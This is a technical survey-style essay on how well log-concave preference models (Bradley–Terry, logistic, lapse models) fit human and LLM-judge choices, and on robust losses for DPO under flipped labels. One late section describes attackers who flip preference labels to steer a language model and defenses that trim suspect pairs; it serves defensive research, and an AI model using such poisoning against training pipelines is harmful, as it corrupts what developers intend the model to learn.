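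Some answers, such as a rating of three out of five, are most likely when the reward is middling. Log-concavity allows an answer's probability to rise and then fall as the reward increases, but not to rise again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding will never make this person prefer vanilla.

A person can pass the chocolate test and still break the condition. For example, someone who answers one question in ten by flipping a coin still picks A more often whenever A improves. But as A's lead rises from −6 to −3, one point at a time, their chance of picking A grows by factors of 1.07, 1.18 and 1.40. The condition requires that these factors not increase.

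A person's choices can violate the condition without serious consequences, because the large-sample bound only requires them to be close to a log-concave model. A violation is mild if some log-concave model approximates the choices well, and structural if none does, whatever values the learner assigns.

### When can an analyst test it?

Suppose people compare three answers with the same reference answer and prefer them to it 60%, 80% and 95% of the time. The logistic link fits these shares exactly if the answers lead the reference in value by 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. A link based on Cauchy noise, which is not log-concave, fits them equally well with leads of 0.32, 1.38 and 6.31. Nobody has measured the values separately, so the analyst can choose values that make almost any rising curve fit. Comparing the three answers with each other tests the link, because the fitted leads already determine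 the shares it predicts. For the best answer against the second best, the logistic link predicts a share of 0.83 and the Cauchy link 0.94.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves a general version for comparisons that report the size of a difference. Its tests check whether differences add up around a loop. For example, if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A should lead C by 2. The tests can't detect any misfit if the comparison graph is a tree, which has no loops, and a design with one fixed reference is a tree. Singh and Davidov found persistent cycles when they checked American professional basketball teams, and they remark that analysts rarely make this check.

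Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the comparison graph for each prompt is a single edge, and no set of comparisons between them can contradict the model. An analyst can still test the model through features that responses to different prompts share, but a failed test might then be due to the choice of features.

Knowing the values in advance also helps. If the options are sounds of known loudness or sums of money, the analyst can plot the share of choices against the difference in value and look at the curve's shape. Money is less straightforward, because the hundredth euro may matter less to a person than the first.

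### Measured response curves

Psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, has the best measurements of such curves. Researchers commonly fit a cumulative normal curve, which is log-concave, and then have to adjust it at the ends. In *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories* (2017), people learned two made-up categories and labeled each stimulus 25 times. Individual beginners' data did not always run from 0 to 1, so the researchers added a random-guessing rate at each end.

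They attribute the missing ends to lapses, which are answers given without regard to the stimulus. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (2013) explains that lapses squeeze the curve vertically but don't otherwise change it. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (2017) notes that a person who lapses on 5% of trials and guesses right on half of them can reach an accuracy of at most 97.5%.

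Estimates of the lapse rate vary. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (2021) found that accuracy on easy two-choice tasks peaked at 95%, which implies a lapse rate of about 10%. It cites earlier work that put the rate below 20%. *Psychophysics with children* (2018) used 16 catch trials, questions so easy that only a lapse should produce an error. Most participants made no errors, and those who did usually made one or two, which correspond to lapse rates of 12.5% and 25%.

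*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021) counts errors as lapses only if they persist however strong the evidence becomes, because a person with poor hearing or eyesight might fail on even the easiest stimulus tested without lapsing. Measuring lapses properly therefore requires questions far easier than those being studied, and preference datasets seldom include any.

With a logistic link and a lapse rate of 10%, the likelihood of picking A stops being log-concave once A trails by more than 1.47, at which point the person picks A 22% of the time. With a lapse rate of 2%, the threshold is 2.3. Log-concavity therefore fits the middle of the measured curves well but fails towards the ends. Labellers may lapse more often than these participants did, because judging two long answers is more tiring than judging a flash or a beep.

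### Do a person's choices fit one scale of value?

Tests of transitivity address whether people have a stable value for each option, which response curves for loudness can't show. Suppose a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) distinguishes several conditions on how often the person picks A over C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to do so at least as often as they pick A over B and at least as often as they pick B over C. The Bradley–Terry model and the simplest Thurstone model imply the strong condition.

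A failure of the strong condition doesn't rule out every log-concave model. Suppose A leads B by 0.9 and B leads C by 0.1, with independent normal noise whose standard deviation is 1 for A and C but 0.1 for B. The person picks A over B 81% of the time, but A over C only 76% of the time. This likelihood is still log-concave if the analyst knows the noise levels. A failure of the weak condition is more serious, because normal noise can't produce it, however unequal or correlated the noise is.

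Amos Tversky reported such failures in 1969. Participants chose repeatedly between gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some participants chose the larger prize when two gambles were nearly alike but the better odds when they were far apart, so their choices formed cycles. Tversky had selected these participants because they showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, and few people in later replications showed it.

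In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. They concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) cites their work for the view that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce, but still recommends checking every ranking for them.

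Regenwetter and colleagues allow a person's ranking to change from one moment to the next, as long as each momentary ranking is transitive. Such a person must satisfy the triangle inequality for any three options:

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) applied this test to choices among five items, with 15 choices for each of the ten pairs. With five or fewer options, choice probabilities that satisfy all of these inequalities always fit some mixture of rankings.

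This defence of transitivity gives log-concavity less support than it might seem to. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in a mood for the order A, B, C, for B, C, A or for C, A, B. The person then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The triangle inequality holds exactly, and each mood's order is coherent. But no fixed values for A, B and C can reproduce this cycle, so every model with one scale of value fails, including all the log-concave ones.

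A group can produce the same cycle if a different person holds each mood's preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if no response beats every other by majority vote, such a cycle must exist, and then no reward model can represent the group's preferences.

### What large preference datasets show

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on about 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 129 models. Predictors that should be useless if the Bradley–Terry model is right improved the fit by more than chance would explain (p = 0.001).

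With so many votes, even a tiny departure is detectable, so the size of the departure matters more than the p-value. The table shows the average loss from predicting each vote before it arrived. Lower is better, and giving each outcome a 50% chance would score 0.6931.

| Prediction method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Elo, a running version of Bradley–Terry | 0.6607 |
| TrueSkill, which uses a normal link | 0.6611 |
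| Several scores per model, which allows cycles | 0.6611 |
| A separate win rate for each pair | 0.6619 |

Dropping the single scale of value did not improve the predictions. Tang and colleagues found that simple methods tend to predict better when each player has few games, because flexible methods need more data. But each language model in the Arena data had about 23,000 comparisons, far more than the typical player in most of their other datasets. In the card game Hearthstone, which also had thousands of games per player, allowing cycles did improve predictions. Chatbot Arena votes therefore seem to depart only mildly from Bradley–Terry when averaged over prompts, though averaging could hide larger departures on individual prompts.

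Agreement between labellers is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because labellers can disagree through noise or because their preferences differ. The labellers whose judgements trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. If all pairs were alike and everyone followed the same logistic model, a score lead of 1.65 would give this rate. The same rate would result if there were no noise, but 84% of people always preferred one answer and 16% always preferred the other. To distinguish noise from differing preferences, researchers need to ask the same person the same question more than once.

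The Moral Machine data, in which people decide whom a runaway car should spare, contain direct evidence of disagreement. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to these human answers. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15%. A single scale fitted to everyone's answers would hide this split.

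### Context and the order of options

People's choices also depend on how and when someone asks. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) lists decoy, anchoring, framing and position effects among the biases that earlier research has linked to preferences.

Position effects are relatively harmless. If people favour whichever answer comes first, that answer's lead increases by some constant. As long as the learner records the order, the likelihood is jointly log-concave in the values and this constant, because it depends only on the difference in values plus the constant.

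When people choose between A and B, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B can make them more likely to pick A. In a random utility model whose values and noise don't depend on the menu, adding an option can't make another option more likely to be chosen, so no such model can reproduce a decoy effect, whatever its noise distribution. Asking about two options at a time keeps decoys off the menu, although people may still remember an option from the previous question.

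### Rankings, ratings and corrections

Log-concave models have done well on rankings. Azari Soufiani and colleagues could distinguish Thurstone's model from Plackett–Luce using election and sushi data, and both models have log-concave likelihoods. But a single ranking can't reveal a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons, because the format forces the person to put the options in order.

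Ratings raise a different difficulty when the learner wants to know a person's position rather than just how good an option is. *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* (2022) describes unfolding theory, in which people judge a statement by how close it is to their own attitude. For example, the probability of agreeing with "Taxes should stay as they are" has one peak, among people content with current taxes. But people who want much lower or much higher taxes both disagree, so the probability of disagreeing falls and then rises along the scale, and is therefore not log-concave in the person's position.

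Comparisons can avoid this. Let θ be the person's ideal tax rate, and suppose the appeal of a proposal falls with its squared distance from θ. If one proposal is at 2 and another at 4, the first is more appealing by (θ − 4)² − (θ − 2)² = 12 − 4θ. The θ² terms cancel, leaving a linear function of θ, so the likelihood of a logistic choice between the two proposals is log-concave in θ.

A correction is a change that a person makes to what a system has done, such as rewriting a sentence or moving a robot's arm. If the learner records only that someone adjusted a thermostat, the likelihood has two peaks, because the person may have been too cold or too hot. Recording that the person turned it up removes one peak. The usual model assumes that people choose noisily among possible changes and that the value of each change is linear in the unknown weights. Under this model, a fully recorded correction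 is a conditional logit choice, so its likelihood is log-concave. But the learner must know which changes the person considered, and people often leave small faults alone because fixing them takes effort.

### Demonstrations by people who plan ahead

Demonstrations can break the condition even when the person makes no mistakes. In the navigation example of Hong and colleagues, "up" has weight exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)), because the person can later choose between goals worth θ and 10 − θ, and the alternative has weight exp(6). Going up is the best move when either goal is worth at least 6, which happens when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as θ grows, so the first step alone isn't enough to infer whether θ is high or low.

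The problem disappears if the learner records the whole path and the person chooses noisily among complete paths. The possible outcomes are then worth θ, 10 − θ and 6. These are all linear in θ, so this is a conditional logit choice and the likelihood of each path is log-concave. If the learner sees only "up", the likelihood is the sum of two path probabilities, and this sum is not log-concave.

Hong and colleagues say that many natural biases still satisfy their assumption, but their experiments support this only indirectly. They measured how the reward error changed with the error in the human model, but didn't measure the curvature of people's choices. Their ten human pilots in Lunar Lander flew to landing pads in three positions, too few to trace how the probability of each action changes as the pad moves. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its assumption fails could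 lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

Planning also affects comparisons of unfinished behaviour, as when a person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. If the person adds up the rewards within each clip, the lead is linear in the rewards and the likelihood is log-concave. The likelihood may not be log-concave if the person also considers what the robot could do next. Dandekar and colleagues give an example in which a risky move leads to a choice between winning 10 and losing 10. The move is worth 10 to someone who expects the robot to choose well, but −4 to someone who expects it to choose well only 30% of the time.

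The first person takes a maximum over later outcomes, as in the navigation example. The second takes a fixed weighted average, which is linear in the two rewards and keeps the likelihood log-concave. Dandekar and colleagues found that priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A learner therefore can't assume that everyone judges the robot by what an ideal robot would do next.

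### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of people to compare answers, because it is cheaper. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) checked two older judges for cycles when they compared answers from three models. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

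Part of the problem was that the judge favored answers in a particular position, a bias Xu and colleagues reduced by showing each pair in both orders. When they averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. Changing the judge's prompt was less effective. *ELSPR* (2025) found only limited improvement from six different templates.

Two studies of newer models seem to disagree. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) asked eight models which of two films they preferred, with 20,000 comparisons per model. Cycles appeared in 3.8% to 12.7% of the triads, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in answers simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry models. The language models were more consistent than Bradley–Terry predicts.

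Chawla and colleagues found the opposite when they compared seven models' choices with a single ranking of the options. Each model judged every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and radioactive half-lives. They measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the shortfall with that in simulations that fitted the best rising curve of any shape. The models' shortfall was larger, even when the researchers fixed the wording and the order in which the options appeared. In the median condition, the excess ranged from almost nothing for one model on city populations to 0.09 for another on moral dilemmas.

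The designs explain much of the difference. Jee and Shaw set the models to give their most likely answer every time and compared many films of similar standing. Under Bradley–Terry, such choices are near coin flips, so it predicts many cycles, but a model that always gives the same answer to a question is less likely to produce them. Jee and Shaw conclude that Bradley–Terry is a conservative approximation. But the models nearly always gave the same answer when a question was repeated, so random noise can't explain most of the remaining cycles. Some may come from the order of the films, and the rest are contradictions that no set of values can represent.

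Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair repeatedly, so their simulations contained little noise and persistent contradictions stood out. They propose that a model draws on several coherent orderings, and a mixture of such orderings often predicted unseen pairs better than a single Bradley–Terry model. But this explanation doesn't fit OLMo 3 7B's results on half-lives, where the excess was 0.077, among the largest in the study, and the mixture contained only one ordering. Their test also assumes that noise has the same distribution for every option, so unequal noise could account for some of the excess.

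### How large are the departures?

The table compares departures from the Bradley–Terry model by how badly the model's best fit describes them. It assumes three options, equally many comparisons per pair, and unlimited data. The last column gives the lowest KL divergence per answer that any choice of values can achieve.

| How people answer | A over B | B over C | A over C | Remaining divergence |
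|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise instead of logistic | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.00004 |
| 10% lapses, neighbours 1 apart | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.00008 |
| 10% lapses, neighbours 3 apart | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| Equal mix of three orders that form a cycle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.057 |

The wrong noise distribution and occasional lapses are mild when values are close together. The divergence caused by lapses grows more than a hundredfold when neighbouring values are 3 apart, so how mild lapses are depends on the questions asked. The cycle is structural, and its divergence is about 700 times that of lapses with close values.

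Decoy effects and undetected differences between people are also structural, because changing the shape of the noise doesn't remove them. Planning ahead and two-sided answers are structural too if the learner receives only the first step or a "disagree" with no direction. The analyst can often restore log-concavity in these two cases by recording the rest of the path or the direction of the disagreement.

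For comparisons between finished answers, the evidence suggests that departures from the condition are mild on average but structural where people's values conflict. The evidence is weakest for demonstrations, where nobody has yet measured how the probability of each action changes with what the person wants.

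## What goes wrong when people slip or guess?

An analyst who expects some lapses can build them into the model. The lapse model assumes that a person answers at random with probability 2ε and otherwise follows the link function F, so the probability of picking A is

p(t) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · F(t).

Setting ε = 0.05 gives the earlier example, in which one answer in ten is a coin flip. If ε is above zero, the likelihood isn't log-concave for any F.

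The floor ε keeps log p(t) from being concave. However far A trails, p(t) never drops below ε, so log p(t) levels off at log ε as t decreases. A concave function that rises at some point must rise at least as steeply everywhere to the left of that point, so it can't level off there.

Heavy-tailed noise breaks log-concavity even without a floor. If F is log-concave, the slope of log F, which is f/F, cannot rise as t increases. For the Cauchy distribution, it rises from 0.10 at t = −10 to 0.43 at t = −2. Under Cauchy noise, a person picks an option that trails by 10 about 3% of the time, compared with 0.005% under logistic noise.

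The same slope is the pull of one answer on the estimate. The table shows it for answers that contradict leads of different sizes.

| Model | Lead of 0 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 5 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 0.80 | 2.37 | 5.19 | 10.1 |
| Logistic noise | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cauchy noise | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Logistic noise with lapses, ε = 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

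The pull never weakens in the two log-concave models. In the other two it fades, which protects the estimate but can create false peaks.

### Four answers about one value

Suppose a learner wants to know the value θ of an option X, and a person compares X with four options of known value. The person prefers X to an option worth 5 but prefers an option worth 7 to X, which suggests that θ is about 6. But the person also prefers X to an option worth −7 and prefers an option worth −5 to X, which suggests that θ is about −6.

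| Log-likelihood at | θ = −6 | θ = 0 | θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −11.6 | −10.0 | −11.6 |
| Lapse model, ε = 0.05 | −3.7 | −5.9 | −3.7 |

The logistic log-likelihood has a single peak, at 0, where two of the answers are wrong by 5 each. At 6, only one answer is badly wrong, but it is wrong by 11. The logistic penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of the error, so two errors of 5 add up to a smaller penalty than one of 11. The model in effect averages the contradictory answers and arrives at a value that neither pair supports.

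In the lapse model, no answer can lower the log-likelihood by more than −log 0.05, or about 3. One absurd answer therefore lowers it less than two, and the log-likelihood has peaks near −6 and 6 with a valley at 0. The model treats one answer as a slip but doesn't determine which one. An optimiser climbs to 6 if it starts at 1 and to −6 if it starts at −1. Cauchy noise also produces two peaks.

Even rare lapses cause this. With ε = 0.001, which means one answer in 500 is a coin flip, the log-likelihood is −7.5 at ±6 and −9.7 at 0.

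If the person then prefers X to an option worth 0, the lapse model favours 6 over −6 by about 18 to 1, while the logistic estimate moves only from 0 to 2.4. Before that choice, though, the logistic likelihood is nearly flat around its peak at 0. The log-likelihood at ±3 is only 0.13 below the maximum, so a learner that reports the whole curve rather than only its peak would show how uncertain its estimate is.

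### Guessing on tests

Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, because people who don't know an answer can guess. The three-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a correct answer as

c + (1 − c) · F(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability, a and b are the item's discrimination and difficulty, and c is the chance of a correct answer from someone of very low ability. Correct answers have a floor at c, so their likelihood is not log-concave in θ. Wrong answers have no floor, and their likelihood stays log-concave.

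For example, suppose c = 0.25 for five items. A test taker gets an easy item right (a = 2, b = −2), a middling one wrong (a = 1, b = 0) and three hard ones right (a = 3, b = 3). The log-likelihood has a peak of −4.8 at an ability of −1.2, where a weak student would have guessed the three hard items correctly, and another of −4.3 at 3.6, where a strong student would have missed an easier one.

Yen, Burket and Sykes (1991), in *Nonunique Solutions to the Likelihood Equation for the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, credit Fumiko Samejima with recognizing that the likelihood can have several peaks. Frederic Lord found no such cases on tests with at least 20 items in the applications he studied. Yen and colleagues examined fourteen achievement tests with 20 to 50 items. Every test had possible answer patterns that gave more than one peak, but at most 3.1% of real examinees produced one. False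 peaks are therefore a minor problem when a person answers dozens of well-calibrated questions, but preference learners often have far fewer answers per person.

A more basic difficulty is that the data may not determine how much people guess. Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, discuss this problem. If every item has a = 1, the probability of a correct answer can be written as

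(e^θ + c·e^b) / (e^θ + e^b).

If c·e^b is the same for every item, the same answers are equally consistent with weaker people who guess and stronger people who never do. Adding a constant k to every person's e^θ and subtracting it from every item's e^b leaves the denominator unchanged, and reducing each c·e^b by k leaves the numerator unchanged. Setting k to the shared value of c·e^b therefore removes all guessing from the test without changing any probability. For example, a person with θ = 0 has a 0.625 probability of correctly answering an item with b = 0 and c = 0.25. With k = 0.25, the person has θ = 0.22, the item has b = −0.29 and no guessing, and the probability is still 0.625.

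Even when the floor is identifiable, a poor estimate of it can make an item's difficulty very uncertain. Thissen and Wainer found this problem and suggested putting a prior on the floor. De Gruijter discusses their finding in *A Comment on 'Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory'*.

### What one blink can do

Researchers in psychophysics also need a ceiling, because people sometimes miss even an obvious stimulus. *The psychometric function I*, by Wichmann and Hill, gives an example in which the fitted curve has no ceiling. An observer has completed 299 trials of a detection task in which guessing is right half the time. The last block uses a strong stimulus, and the observer gets its first 49 trials right but blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. That one error lowers the fitted curve's slope from 1.045 to 0.560.

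A curve without a ceiling below 100% assigns almost zero probability to an error on such a strong stimulus. The fit can make the error more probable only by flattening the whole curve, even though the other blocks contradict the flatter shape. When Wichmann and Hill allowed the fitted lapse rate to vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope stayed at 1.062.

They then simulated observers with lapse rates of up to 5%. Fits that assumed no lapses underestimated the slope by as much as 30%, and more trials did not reduce the bias. With 960 trials, the true slope was often outside the 95% confidence interval. Fixing the lapse rate at a small positive number helped only if that number was within about 0.01 of the true rate.

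Wichmann and Hill removed nearly all the bias with 480 trials or more by letting the lapse rate vary within a narrow range. They kept the range narrow because the lapse rate trades off against the slope and threshold. Their estimates of the lapse rate were still poor, because lapses are rare and only those on easy trials stand out from ordinary errors. A preference learner could use the same method if its data included some very easy questions.

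### Flipped labels and convex losses

Machine learning researchers describe the same trade-off in terms of losses. A convex loss, the counterpart of a log-concave likelihood, has no local minima that aren't also global, but absurd answers continue to influence the estimate. A loss that ignores those answers cannot be convex.

Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their 2010 theorem on how random label flips can damage a linear model. It covers smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss, that never increase with the lead of the recorded answer, slope downwards when the lead is zero and approach zero as the lead grows. For each such loss and any flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a dataset with three kinds of question that a linear model can classify perfectly. Yet once the labels are flipped at that rate, the linear model that minimises the loss is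 wrong half the time on the unflipped data, even when it is trained on unlimited data.

An example with the logistic loss shows the mechanism. Suppose options have two features, and a person always picks the option with more of the first feature. There are three kinds of comparison, and one answer in ten is recorded backwards.

| Share of comparisons | Better option's lead on feature 1 | Better option's lead on feature 2 | Fitted probability of picking it |
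|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 1/4 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 1/2 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.47 |

The best logistic weights are 2.45 for the first feature and 9.27 for the second, although the person ignores the second. The fit therefore predicts the wrong choice in half of all comparisons. Weights of 100 and 0 would get every comparison right, but each flipped answer in the first row would then lower the log-likelihood by about 100. The best fit therefore has a small first weight and uses the second feature to explain the second row, which makes its predictions for the third row worse. Without flips, the weights could grow without limit and every prediction would be right.

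The theorem depends on the linear model as well as the loss. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) points out that randomly flipping fewer than half the labels does not change which answer is more common. If a person picks A with probability p and a share ρ of labels is flipped, A is recorded with probability (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ, which is above 1/2 exactly when p is. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would still favour the right option in each pair, but it would need more data and could not represent a preference as one score per option.

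They also found a convex loss that is exempt from the theorem for linear models. This "unhinged" loss is 1 − z, where z is the lead that the model gives the recorded answer. For any dataset, flips multiply the average slope of this loss by 1 − 2ρ without changing its direction, so the best weights of a given length stay the same. In the example, a model trained with the unhinged loss gets every comparison right despite the flips.

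Flips have no effect on the ranking of models if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that among convex losses only straight lines satisfy this condition. If ℓ(z) is convex, so is its mirror image ℓ(−z), and two convex functions can sum to a constant only if both are straight lines. A sloping line has no lower limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It also has no curvature, so the bound of 2/c does not apply, and an arbitrary limit on the weights determines the size of the inferred rewards.

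A loss can be unaffected by flips and still be inaccurate. Long and Servedio constructed another dataset with three kinds of question on which the unhinged loss is wrong half the time even without flips. Similarly, in linear models, flips shrink the squared loss's solution without changing its direction, but in the example above that solution gets the third kind of comparison wrong even on clean data. IPO's loss has this form, so its constant curvature keeps rewards finite but doesn't guarantee that they are in the right order.

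A strong prior is a compromise. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that heavy regularisation makes many standard convex losses behave like the unhinged loss, because these losses are almost linear near zero. A strong prior also fixes the example, and the penalised likelihood stays strongly log-concave. But it makes all the inferred rewards small, and their size then depends more on the prior than on the person.

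Other researchers gave up convexity. Yoav Freund's BrownBoost uses a non-convex loss to combine many simple classifiers into one. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental evidence that BrownBoost handles flipped labels better than convex methods, and gives a heuristic for setting its parameters.

### Preference losses for wrong labels

Since 2024, researchers have applied these ideas to language models, mostly by changing the DPO loss. One of the first methods, rDPO, uses a known flip rate ρ to correct the loss so that its average over flipped data equals the ordinary loss on clean data. For the logistic loss, the correction subtracts ρz/(1 − 2ρ). The corrected loss is still convex in z, but it has no lower limit. If ρ = 0.1, there is no finite estimate for any pair on which people pick the same answer more than 90% of the time.

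*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses bounded losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. One is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), which is the probability the model gives to the answer the person rejected. Minimising it maximises the average probability of the recorded answers, whereas DPO maximises their average log-probability.

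Researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after flipping some labels. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the model's answers beat reference answers.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO, given the true flip rate | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.3% | 60.4% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 57.0% | 56.6% | 62.8% |
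| 40% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did best in each row, but it was three points ahead even with no added flips, so resistance to those flips explains only part of its lead. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's score by just five points, much less than the drop to chance that is possible in Long and Servedio's worst case.

The sigmoid loss recovers the order of the options but not the size of the differences between them. If people pick the better of any two options more than half the time, the loss keeps falling as the rewards move apart in the right order, so no finite rewards minimize it. In Xing's example of uneven attention, where the Bradley–Terry fit wrongly puts B ahead of A, the sigmoid loss puts A first. Nishimori and colleagues state their ranking theorem for a broader class of losses that includes the logistic loss, but Xing's example contradicts the theorem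 for that loss. Their proof assumes the model can fit each pair separately, which it can't do because it gives each option a single score.

They also say that their method handles a labeller who always favours one model's answers, regardless of quality, but no loss could recover the answers' quality from that labeller's choices alone. Their guarantee assumes that every pair has the same chance of a flipped label, though they acknowledge that people make more mistakes when the answers are similar.

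#### Estimating who is reliable

Cao, Xu and colleagues (*RE-PO*, 2025) fit a lapse model with a separate reliability η for each labeller. The recorded answer has probability ηF(h) + (1 − η)F(−h), where h is the lead that the language model gives it, so 1 − η corresponds to ε. They note that the likelihood is not concave. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and retraining with those estimates as weights.

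Suppose η = 0.9 and the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.02. The label is then correct with probability

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.16.

The label's pull on the model, which is this weight minus the model's own probability, is 0.14, compared with 0.98 under DPO. Whenever η is above 1/2, the weight is larger than the model's probability, so a suspicious label has a weaker pull but never reverses the direction of training. Cao and colleagues write, incorrectly, that a label with a low enough weight does reverse it.

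Reversing every reward difference and replacing every reliability η with 1 − η leaves the likelihood unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data alone whether labellers are reliable or mostly wrong, so the algorithm's result depends on where it starts. Cao and colleagues start every reliability between 0.5 and 1 and begin from models that already follow instructions well. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the algorithm to treat the wrong labels as reliable. Their proof that the algorithm finds the true reliabilities assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences.

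On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with reference answers, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 40.8% to 44.1%. The training datasets don't identify labellers, so the method used one reliability value for all the data. With a dataset that records 227 labellers, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

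The Mistral result depended on the starting reliability. A starting value of 0.9 worked best. Values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 cut the gain over DPO by more than half, with win rates of 30.9% to 31.4%.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also learns weights for the labels and allows different flip rates in the two directions. The ideal weights depend on the clean preference probabilities, which are unknown, so the method uses the weights' theoretical form to build a prior for them.

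#### Keeping the loss convex

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) keeps the logistic loss and changes the data. It considers an attacker who flips up to K labels to steer the model. If the policy's scores are linear in known features, flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the distance between the two answers' features. Before training starts, the learner can therefore calculate which flips would do the most harm, without knowing which labels are wrong. It removes the K pairs with the largest distances or, in a softer version, gives them less weight.

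The remaining loss is convex, and Yang and colleagues bound how far the attacked model can end up from one trained on clean data. The bound divides the change in the gradient by the loss's smallest curvature, as in the large-sample argument for misspecified models. It requires an upper limit on the number of flipped labels and assumes that training stays within a bounded region.

Even when nobody attacks, discarding pairs with large feature differences can make the estimate less stable, because those pairs supply much of the curvature. In the explicit form of the bound on the change in pull, the allowance for discarded data is at least as large as the largest change that K flips could cause in ordinary DPO. The evidence for trimming therefore comes from the experiments rather than this bound. In the experiments, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on the pairs it removes.

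*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose lead would change a lot if the model changed slightly. The method doesn't model wrong labels, but it predicted held-out preferences better than methods designed to handle them, both when labels were flipped at random and when the flips favoured shorter answers.

#### Making the pull fade to zero

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want a loss under which a wrong label's influence vanishes as the label becomes more extreme. They prove that DPO, IPO, rDPO and two other variants lack this property. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a label's influence by F(h)^γ, where F(h) is the probability the model gives that label. With γ = 2, a label with a probability of 1% has its influence reduced to one ten-thousandth of what it would be without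 this factor.

When 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset were flipped, an eight-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63.1% if trained with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% if trained with DPO. In tests by Cao and colleagues, who flipped no additional labels, Hölder-DPO beat DPO by 1.6 points on the Mistral model but trailed it by 1.5 points on the Llama model.

A fading pull also makes the starting point matter. If the model begins with a large lead for the wrong answer, correct labels look like outliers and hardly affect it. Training normally starts at the reference model, where h is zero for every pair and no label looks like an outlier yet, so false peaks are less of a danger than in the four-answer example, but still possible.

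Hölder-DPO can also estimate what share of labels are wrong, but the estimate depends on γ. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a film-review task, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2 and 41% with γ = 6. An analyst with real data would not know the true share, and so could not tell which estimate was closer.

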